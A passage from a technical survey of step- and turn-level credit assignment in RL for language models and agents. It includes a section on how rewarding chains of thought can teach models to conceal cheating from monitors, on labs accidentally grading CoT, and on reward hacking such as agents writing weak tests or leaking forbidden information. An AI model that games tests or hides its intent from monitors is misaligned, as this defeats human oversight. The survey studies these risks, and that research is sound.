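where $Z$ rescales the scores of all possible tokens to sum to one. A low score marks a token that is typical of wrong responses. Their method, cDPO, multiplies each token's log-ratio in the rejected response by $1-s_t$, so suspicious tokens count more. Over three models, it averaged 77.2% on GSM8K and 33.4% on MATH500. DPO with an added imitation loss reached 75.4% and 32.3%, and plain DPO at most 71.3% and 30.5%. Much of the gain over plain DPO is thus available without finding any critical tokens.

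### When the PRM misplaces the error

Every online method of this kind depends on finding the right step. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes soundness mistakes, where a verifier accepts a wrong prefix, from completeness mistakes, where it rejects a right one. In VPPO, a soundness mistake puts the first error too late, and a completeness mistake puts it too early. For the earlier pair of one right and one failed response, the failed one gets these advantages without the floor:

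| Where the PRM puts the first error | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 (too early) | −0.06 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Step 3 (correct) | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| Step 4 (too late) | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.69 |
| Nowhere | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Liu and colleagues consider it harmless to place the first error too early, because the reward still goes only to correct steps. This is nearly true, though step 2 is penalised slightly more than under an outcome reward alone. Placing the first error too late removes most of the penalty on the faulty addition. If all responses in the group failed this way, the mean would be 0.375 and the faulty addition would get +0.125, so training would reinforce it.

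They therefore chose a strict threshold. On 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced how often the PRM placed the error too late from 14.6% to 7.3%, but increased how often it placed the error too early from 11.2% to 25.0%. Shortening the rewarded prefix probably also helps, because it removes the reward from the last tokens before the supposed error, where a missed error is most likely to be.

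Better locators would help further. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes one trained by reinforcement learning on labelled steps. For a failed attempt, 70% of its reward is the product of two scores, one for accepting correct steps and one for catching mistakes, so a locator that approves or rejects every step scores zero on this part. The other 30% rewards a correct verdict on the whole attempt, so the locator can start learning before it can find any errors.

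### Errors that the response later corrects

First-error labels cannot represent a recovery. The definition used by Jia and colleagues counts any text that extends an erroneous prefix as erroneous. VPPO avoids part of this problem because it does not apply the PRM to correct responses, so it does not penalise an error that the policy corrects before reaching the right answer.

The problem remains if the response fails for another reason. Suppose the policy writes 82 and corrects it to 62, but then wrongly divides by three and answers 20.67. VPPO penalises everything from 82 onwards, including the correction. This should matter most for models that reason at length and often revise their work. Liu and colleagues did not test such models.

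*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) proposes a different rule for such models. In a wrong response, the rule penalises only the thoughts that match the final answer and rewards the others. Here it would penalise the division by three and reward the correction, but it would also reward the thought that first produced 82.

There is little direct evidence on how step rewards affect a model's ability to recover from errors. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on solutions with a planted error. It reached 31% accuracy when a judge gave partial rewards for early steps and 34% with an outcome reward alone. Each setup was run only once, with an effective batch size of four, so the difference may be due to chance.

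### Correct steps on a hopeless path

A response can go many steps without an error and still have no prospect of success, for example when it attempts an induction proof of a theorem that needs a counting argument. A PRM trained to predict value, such as the one in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), should score these steps close to zero, but VPPO rewards them.

If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ after a correct opening, and the opening falls within the rewarded prefix whenever it fails, the opening's expected return is

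$$p + (1-p)\alpha = \alpha + (1-\alpha)p$$

The prefix reward therefore multiplies the differences in expected return between correct openings by $1-\alpha$. An opening that succeeds 40% of the time and one that never succeeds have expected returns of 0.4 and 0 under an outcome reward, 0.7 and 0.5 with $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0.94 and 0.9 with $\alpha = 0.9$. The better opening always has the higher expected return, but at $\alpha = 0.9$ the two barely differ, which may be why accuracy fell. If every response in the group fails, VPPO can make the opening that never succeeds more likely.

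Such openings appear to be common. In Lin and colleagues' sample of 100 failed MATH responses, the critical token came before the human-annotated error in 56 cases and after it in 31. So in more than half of the failures, the model had almost no chance of reaching a correct answer even before it made an error. However, 64 failed continuations do not prove that the model cannot succeed from a given prefix, and a prefix that the policy cannot yet finish may become useful later in training.

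The clearest failure occurred in training agents. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports preliminary experiments that gave credit to the turns before the first error. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the task score was 42 points lower than with the same training without this credit, because the policy could earn credit by browsing correctly without buying anything. In a task that required searching for information and then answering, success fell to 0%, and 96% of attempts never gave an answer.

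VPPO partly prevents this because a failed response earns no prefix reward if the PRM finds no error in it. A policy therefore gains nothing by writing a few correct steps and stopping, but it could still earn the reward by ending with an obvious mistake.

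## Assigning credit to the turns of a tool-using agent

An agent is a language model that works on a task by acting, reading the result and acting again. It may search a website, run a program or ask a user a question. An action together with its result is a turn, and turns replace reasoning steps as the unit of credit. Often the only reward comes at the end of the task. In his survey, Zhang puts simulated household and shopping tasks at 5 to 20 turns, and software repairs on the SWE-bench benchmark at 20 to more than 100. In one SWE-bench setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

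### A failed shopping episode

Suppose an agent has to buy black men's running shorts for under 30 dollars. It opens a men's pair, finds that it comes only in grey, goes back, opens a women's pair and buys it. With plausible chances of success, the episode looks like this:

| Turn | Chance before | Once the agent has acted | Once it sees the result | Credit for the action | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
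| 1. Search for the shorts | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 2. Open a men's pair | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3. Go back to the results | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 4. Open a women's pair | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5. Select black | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 6. Buy | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

The change in value over a turn now has two parts:

$$V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=\bigl[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\bigr]+\bigl[V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr]$$

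The first bracket is the advantage of the action. The second is luck, which averages to zero over the possible results. In a mathematical solution, the written step fully determines the next state, so there is no luck. In the agent's case, opening the men's pair was sensible, but comparing the chances before and after turn 2 would give −0.1. GRPO would give all six turns the same negative advantage.

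Three other assumptions from mathematics also fail:

- An action often has no clear correctness. The agent could still have left the women's page with the back button, and logging in before posting a comment is necessary even though it leads away from the page.
- The text so far may leave out part of the state, such as the colours on pages the agent has not opened.
- Sampling continuations from the middle of an episode requires restoring the environment. A simulator may allow this, but a live website can change between visits, and nobody can take back an email.

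### A learned value model

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, score each action by the chance of success after it, so they need no notion of correctness. They learn this chance from complete episodes without restarting any of them. An earlier paper, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), uses the name AgentPRM for a separate method. Training goes like this:

1. The policy attempts each task 16 times, and each episode gets its usual reward.
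2. The value model reads the history and the action of turn $t$, but not the result, and predicts the chance of success, $M_t$.
3. GAE combines the later predictions and the final reward into an advantage $\hat A_t$. The target for the turn is $\hat Q_t = M_{t-1}+\hat A_t$, and the target for the last turn is the reward itself.
4. The model trains on the loss below, and the next batch uses its updated predictions.

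$$L=\tfrac12\bigl(M_t-\hat Q_t\bigr)^2+\beta\bigl[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\bigr]^2$$

Xi and colleagues call the first term promise and the second progress, and weight them with $\beta = 1$. They set GAE's $\lambda$ to 0.95, so the targets stay close to the final reward. If the model already predicted the chances in the table, this one failed episode would give turn 2 a target of 0.08 instead of 0.7. Successful episodes with similar turns have to raise the estimate again.

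The progress term treats $M_{t-1}$ as the value before turn $t$, which is correct only if the previous action's result was certain. In the shopping episode, turn 3 gets 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, although going back was right, because the term counts the bad luck of turn 2 against it. Even if the WebShop simulator always returns the same page for the same click, the value model still has to predict what is on unseen pages.

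Xi and colleagues tested the model mainly by using it to guide beam search. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, eight partial episodes and eight candidate actions for each, success on WebShop was 76.0%, compared with 57.0% for an outcome model and 54.5% for a model that predicts value without the progress term. On BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, it beat the value-only model by just 0.7 points. Beam search has to continue several episodes from the same point, so it needs an environment that can be copied, although training the value model does not.

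On WebShop, labels from continuations took 1.9 times as many sampled tokens and reached 70.5%. However, these were hard labels, which often count a poor turn as good when there are 16 continuations. The 5.5-point difference also comes from only 100 test tasks.

The experiments provide little evidence about turn-level credit in reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues trained policies with PPO and report more stable improvement than with other reward models. But they used their reward model's score at the final turn as the reward for the whole episode, so the scores of earlier turns never entered the update directly.

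### A critic that sees the reference solution

An agent's actions can be much easier to judge with information that the agent lacks. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to write Python functions for a user who at first gives only a rough description. The agent can ask questions for up to ten rounds, and its final code must pass ten hidden tests. Another language model plays the user and answers from a reference solution.

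The agent never sees the reference, but the critic that scores its turns does. Suppose the reference function skips weekends. The critic can then recognise "Should weekends count?" as a useful question before the user has replied. Training has two stages:

1. Zhou and colleagues collect 15,000 episodes and pair better and worse attempts at the same task. The critic learns to give the better attempt a higher total score.
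2. For each turn in the stored episodes, the policy writes 16 possible replies. The critic ranks them, and DPO trains the policy to prefer a reply from the upper half over one from the lower half. Nobody has to send these replies to the user.

The critic's score for a turn of $L$ tokens is its average log-ratio:

$$A_\theta(o_t,a_t,c)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)}$$

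Here $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the reply, and $c$ is the reference solution. Without the division by $L$, the policy wrote shorter and shorter replies, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

As with the implicit PRM, training constrains only the total credit over an episode, so the division among turns is poorly determined. The proof that justifies using totals also assumes a deterministic environment. In the shopping episode, the credits for the actions sum to −0.3, but the chance of success fell by 0.5. A critic trained on totals would have to assign the remaining −0.2, which was due to luck, to some turn.

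A critic that sees the reference solution can reward lucky guesses. For example, an agent that skips weekends without asking gets a high score if the reference also skips them. Zhou and colleagues prove that these errors cancel on average across hidden solutions, because the same guess gets a low score on other tasks. The proof covers policy-gradient updates with exact advantages, but their experiments use DPO with a learned critic.

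The table gives success rates on 1,000 programming tasks for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful episodes | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole episodes | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Without the reference solution, scoring turns did worse than comparing whole episodes, so the gain depends on that extra information and not on finer credit alone. With only 3,000 training episodes, the full method also did worse than DPO on whole episodes. The approach suits tasks with a reference solution, which many real requests lack.

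### One yes-or-no question per turn

In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (November 2026), Fan, Zheng and colleagues introduce DM-PRM, which uses Jev 1.13 instead of training a critic. Jev 1.13 is a closed commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The researchers give it the task, the first observation and a log of all actions and results, including whether the episode succeeded. For each turn, they ask it whether "THIS step" made "progress toward completing the task".

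The question also defines progress for each environment. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, visiting an unsearched place that could hold a needed object counts as progress, but returning to a searched place without a reason does not. In principle, this credits sensible actions even when their results are unlucky. In one successful episode, however, fruitless searches got less credit than the turns that found and delivered a potato, so the scores still depend partly on luck.

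If $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of "yes" for turn $k$ of episode $i$, the advantage of every token in that turn is

$$A_{i,k}=A^{\text{RL}}_{i,k}+w\,\frac{p_{i,k}-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

where $A^{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary advantage, for example from GRPO, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all turns in the group. The weight $w$ is 1 on ALFWorld and 0.3 on WebShop. Each turn gets credit only for its own score, so the policy cannot raise the return of a bad turn by adding good ones after it. But this bonus is not potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy is best.

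On WebShop, comparing every turn with the same mean teaches the agent to browse. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average and searches 0.46. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 episodes within three iterations. Fan and colleagues therefore replace $\mu$ with the mean for the same kind of action. With their measured averages, an assumed $\sigma$ of 0.25 and plausible scores for the shopping episode, the credits before weighting are:

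| Turn | Score | Average for this kind | Credit against all turns | Credit against the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the shorts | 0.50 | 0.46 | +1.20 | +0.16 |
| 2. Open a men's pair | 0.50 | 0.25 | +1.20 | +1.00 |
| 4. Open a women's pair | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| 6. Buy | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.68 | −0.20 |

The second version still separates the two products, but it no longer favours searching over buying.

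Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 150 iterations, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per iteration. They added DM-PRM to GRPO and to two methods that already give turns separate credit. GiGPO compares the outcomes of episodes that pass through the same state, and GraphGPO builds a graph of the visited states and credits turns by their distance from success. The table gives success rates:

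| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The ALFWorld gains over GRPO are well established, with three runs per method and a 95% interval of 17 to 30 points in familiar rooms. The WebShop gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO are smaller than the variation between runs. In addition, 91% of the test goals in WebShop's standard split also appear in training. On goals absent from training, DM-PRM raised GRPO from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run each. PPO scored 54.4% on ALFWorld and 51.5% on WebShop, but these figures come from another paper.

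The content of the scores matters. Fan and colleagues also replaced the decision model with a simple rule that gave 1 to any valid action with a new effect and 0 to all others. After 60 iterations, success in familiar rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM, with one run each. The policy had learned to look around and examine things, which earned points under the rule but didn't help complete the task.

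The source of the decision model's knowledge is less clear. Its training data are unknown and may include these benchmarks, and the question text gives it hints about good strategy. DM-PRM may therefore partly transfer another model's skill to the policy. It costs only about 12 cents and takes about ten seconds per ALFWorld iteration. All the experiments use only one small policy and two simulators.

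### When every episode fails

In the first iteration, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and in 14 of 16 WebShop groups. These groups give GRPO no training signal about the task, only a small penalty for invalid actions. DM-PRM can still rank the turns because its scores differ within a failed episode.

The nine ALFWorld groups contain 3,600 turns. Turns in which the agent went somewhere new or opened or handled an object made up 21% of the total, but 93% of the 10% of turns with the highest credit. In one failed attempt, reaching the fridge and taking a potato scored high, while actions that had no effect scored near zero. This is consistent with the faster start of training with DM-PRM, which was ahead of GRPO from the tenth iteration in all three ALFWorld runs. However, Fan and colleagues did not test DM-PRM on failed groups alone, so it is unknown how much of the gain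 comes from those groups.

### Imagined alternatives and real reruns

Other critics estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Zhang describes three from March 2026. HCAPO has a language model read the finished episode and write alternative continuations for each turn. C3 replaces a turn with a default action and subtracts the predicted reward from the actual one. CCPO treats each turn as a treatment in a causal model, and its formal guarantee holds only if no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

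Suppose such a critic replaces turn 4 with opening a second men's pair and predicts a 70% chance of success. The credit for opening the women's pair is then 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. But the agent never opened the second men's pair, so the prediction depends on a guess about whether that pair comes in black, which the episode's outcome doesn't show. If the pair also comes only in grey, the prediction is far too high.

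These scores are therefore model predictions until someone tests them by rerunning the environment. In a simulator, one could restore the session after turn 3 and run each choice 20 times. If opening the women's pair led to success 20% of the time and opening the other pair 70%, the difference of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.14. For a live website that nobody can reset, this test requires a copy of the site, which may behave differently.

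## What rewarding the reasoning does to oversight

Safety is another reason to use process rewards. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a response to the ticket problem that reaches the right answer through the false line "72 + 10 = 62" earns the full reward. A process reward favours steps that a person would endorse. This makes solutions easier to check and stops training from reinforcing right answers that rest on wrong steps.

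### Right answers reached by wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned only from final answers. Starting with five worked examples in its prompt, it wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and was fine-tuned on those with the right answer, over several rounds. Another imitated the dataset's human-written solutions.

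They also trained an outcome reward model and a process reward model (PRM), using human step labels for the PRM. Both models score every step, and both could be used to choose among 96 solutions to a test problem or to guide further training.

The final-answer error below is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. For the reasoning error, annotators checked solutions to 200 problems that each version had answered correctly and counted the solutions with at least one wrong step.

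| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
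| Human solutions, then outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM's scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, supervision on final answers alone gave nearly the same accuracy as supervision on complete solutions, and it took at most four tokens per question instead of hundreds. But the reasoning was wrong much more often. One solution to a problem about face masks reached the right total of 12 after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The exact error rates are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error, and 31.7% if one was enough.

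Low reasoning error did not require human step labels. The outcome model was trained on outcome labels, but its scores for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for the model than working out the final answer. Training on its scores therefore gave much of the benefit of process feedback. The process reward model did no better, but it had only 1,560 labelled solutions to learn from.

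They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Even within mathematics, it seems to depend on how difficult the problems are. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s outcome-based labels missed faulty reasoning behind right answers far more often than the one trained on human labels.

### Whether safer supervision costs accuracy

Developers may avoid a safer method if it makes their models less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because their PRM selected correct answers more often than an outcome model. They did not know how far this would hold outside mathematics, and they used the PRM only to select answers, not to train a policy.

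Later training experiments support the weaker claim that a process reward need not lower accuracy. Cheng and colleagues' PRM gave better results than verifiable rewards alone, but Gao and colleagues' summed step scores and Liu and colleagues' averaged step scores gave worse results than outcome rewards alone. All three groups measured success by final answers, so their results do not show whether the reasoning became more trustworthy.

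The claim is even less certain for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, because Liu and colleagues switched this mode off and Xiong and colleagues did not test their judge on such models.

### When the reward depends on how reasoning looks

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Developers oversee the model by having a second model, the monitor, read this reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

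Rewarding the reasoning can make it less useful for oversight. Suppose a grader penalises any mention of cheating on a programming test. A policy can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. If cheating still earns the reward for passing the test, hiding it earns more reward than stopping, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will miss it.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that optimising the chain of thought to meet a criterion may improve performance at first, but does not remove all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore advised against putting strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought.

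*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) disputes that this loss is inevitable and proposes rewarding reasoning that is informative about the output. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning, $O$ the output, and $Y$ the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The mutual information $I(O;Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt does. It has two parts:

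$$I(O;Z\mid X) = I(Y;Z\mid X) + I(O;Z\mid X,Y)$$

Training can raise the left side without any labels for $Y$, so nobody has to identify examples of cheating first. But it might raise only the last term, for instance if the reasoning describes the program's variables in more detail but still omits the cheat. The paper's argument that monitoring cannot get worse assumes that training never removes relevant information from the reasoning. That assumption is disputed because optimisation might remove incriminating information.

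### What developers say they do

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for the evidence developers should have before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports one guideline that automated graders, the models or programs that score responses, should not be able to see the chain of thought, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring.

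OpenAI already had a policy against grading chains of thought but did not always follow it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that graders scored the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

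Anthropic had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of chains of thought in Opus 4.6. Developers who decide not to grade the reasoning therefore also need to check that their training software keeps it from the reward function.

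Even perfect compliance might not keep the reasoning informative. One warning sign is controllability, a model's ability to change its reasoning on request, because a model that can do this could also disguise what it is doing. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that tested this ability with tasks such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cut the success rate more than tenfold.

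Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can also increase this control. Better pretraining and some architecture changes also let models solve more problems without writing any reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. These evaluations could detect a decline whatever its cause.

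### Which rewards put pressure on private reasoning

The objection to grading a chain of thought does not apply equally to all the methods for finer credit. It depends on what the reward responds to:

| What determines the reward | Example | Pressure to make private reasoning look good |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's opinion of a written proof or an agent's actions | *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DM-PRM | Indirect |
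| A judge's or PRM's opinion of the private reasoning | CAPO's judge applied to a chain of thought | Direct |
| The outcome, divided among steps by resampling | VinePPO, SPO | None |

A proof is meant for readers, so someone has to judge it, and the main risk is reward hacking, where a proof convinces the judge but contains an error. If no grader reads the private reasoning, a monitor can still search it for signs that the model knew about the error. Rewarding the proof may still affect the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both and the update for a successful proof usually also reinforces the reasoning before it. A model that learns to gloss over errors in its proofs may start to do the same in its reasoning.

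A grader that reads the private reasoning gives the policy a direct incentive to hide things from a monitor. Checking only for mathematical errors is probably less harmful than penalising talk of cheating, because it does not target the policy's intentions. But if every visible mistake reduces the reward, the policy still has an incentive to leave out doubts and failed attempts, which a monitor would want to see.

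Many PRM experiments in mathematics don't separate the model's reasoning from the solution it presents. The four steps of the ticket response, for example, are both, and the model writes no separate private text. Results from such models are weak evidence of how the same reward would affect a hidden chain of thought.

Resampling estimates a step's value from the outcomes of completions sampled after it, without judging the step's content, so more reassuring wording earns no extra reward unless it changes the outcome. The outcome reward can still be faulty. If a program can pass its tests by cheating, the step that sets up the cheat raises the chance of passing and gets a positive advantage. Finer credit assignment then reinforces the cheat more precisely, though it adds no reward for concealing it.

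Learned reward models can put pressure on how a policy words its reasoning, even when they are trained only on outcomes. The implicit PRM in PRIME, for example, computes its score from the text, so a policy could raise the score through wording alone. PPO's value network also takes the reasoning as input, but it serves as a baseline, so it should add much less of this pressure.

### MONA and approval without outcomes

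An agent's early actions can also influence how people or programs judge its later ones. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction, which might steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action, and each rating affects only that action, training does not reward the steering.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this idea into a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Instead of crediting an action with all later reward, MONA credits action $a$ in state $s$ only with

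$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

They tested MONA on programming tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash:

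1. The agent reads a task and writes ten test cases. A language model rewards tests that are valid and correct, but ignores whether they cover the whole task.
2. The agent writes a program, and its reward depends mainly on how many of its own tests the program passes.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime. If all ten tests use prime numbers, they are correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them. With plausible rewards, the first action gets this credit:

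| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes and other numbers | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Primes only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours useless tests because they make the reward for the program easier to earn. MONA gives useless tests the same credit as useful ones, so the agent has no incentive to weaken its tests.

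Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write simple tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that it had not written. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the later reward counted towards the first action. The model had been prompted to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often such cheating would arise in ordinary use.

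In MONA, approval of a step must not depend on what actually happens next. This rules out step rewards based on continuations, including those of *Math-Shepherd* and VinePPO. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a frozen model finished the task, reward hacking returned, because the agent learned to pass forbidden information to that model. MONA therefore does not use the link between a step and its later outcome that most credit-assignment methods try to measure.

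It also does not prevent some kinds of cheating. In the programming task, the agent could cheat in a single action by writing a program that stores the expected output for each test. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about an action's likely benefits. Letting it explain the action before approval could help the overseer, but Farquhar and colleagues note that this can make such single-step cheating more likely. An overseer who judges only the action does not have to grade the private reasoning.

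An agent trained with MONA cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players at first but later proved brilliant. MONA would have had difficulty learning it. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended more monitoring before any use of MONA. They intended MONA for much more capable systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.

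## Judging whether a reported gain comes from finer credit

A paper that proposes a step or token reward usually shows that a model trained with it beats one trained with GRPO. But the two models may also differ in tuning, computation, training data or luck. Before attributing the gain to the reward, a reader can check five things in turn:

1. The baseline uses an outcome reward, with the same starting model, the same data and equally careful tuning.
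2. Both methods use the same total compute, including continuations and judging.
3. An ablation removes the fine-grained reward and changes nothing else.
4. Each method has several training runs with different random seeds.
5. The researchers fixed the rule for choosing a checkpoint before they saw the test scores.

### Baselines and compute

A single setting can account for most of the gap between two methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, compares PPO with GRPO on MATH. PPO did much worse than GRPO with GAE's $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but nearly matched it with $\lambda = 1$. At 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a weight of only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, so the credit given to early tokens depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions.

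The score before training can also be misleading. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that the size of the improvement was unclear in most of them, because the starting model's score was well below its official one. A low starting score inflates gains over the untrained model, but not necessarily gains over another trained model.

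In an equal-compute comparison, the baseline also gets the compute that the new method spends on scoring. By the earlier estimate, sampling nine continuations per step takes about 31 times as much compute as generating the response. If the new method samples eight responses per prompt, plain GRPO could sample 256 with the same compute. On a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time, eight responses all fail with probability 0.85, but 256 all fail with probability 0.006. A larger group would therefore provide a training signal on many hard problems without finer credit.

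According to Zhang, no paper has systematically tested whether a fixed budget is better spent on more responses or on more precise credit. He expects precise credit to be worth more as responses get longer.

The token limit at test time also affects the size of a reported gain. SPO-tree's lead, for example, shrank at higher limits. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. This raises the score on a test that does not penalise wrong answers, even without any gain in knowledge.

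### Separating the reward from everything else

New methods often add data or another model, which can account for part of a reported gain. In RLMEC, most of the gain in mathematics came from imitating corrected solutions. For a PRM, a useful control is to give every step the average score of its response. The policy then still benefits from the PRM's overall score for the response, but not from differences in score between steps.

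A stricter control shuffles the scores among the steps of each response. In the failed ticket response, scores of +0.8, +0.7, −0.6 and −0.5 might become −0.6, +0.8, +0.7 and −0.5, so the faulty addition gets +0.7. The average and spread stay the same. If the policy improves just as much with the shuffled scores, the gain does not come from locating the error.

### Sampling error on 30 problems

One year of the AIME competition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model attempts each problem once and solves 20% on average, the standard error of its score is

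$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{30}} = 0.073$$

or 7.3 points. For the difference between two such models, it is about 10 points if their errors are independent. On 500 problems, a model at 80% has a standard error of only 1.8 points.

Many papers average over repeated attempts, which removes only part of this error. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving problem $i$. With $M$ problems and $k$ attempts at each, the standard error satisfies

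$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{M}\left[\frac{\mathrm{mean}\bigl(p_i(1-p_i)\bigr)}{k} + \mathrm{var}(p_i)\right]$$

The first term is luck in the attempts, and the second is luck in which problems the exam happens to contain. Suppose the model solves 10 of the 30 problems 60% of the time and never solves the other 20:

| Attempts per problem | Error from attempts | Error from choice of problems | Total |
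|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 points | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 8 | 1.8 points | 5.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 64 | 0.6 points | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |

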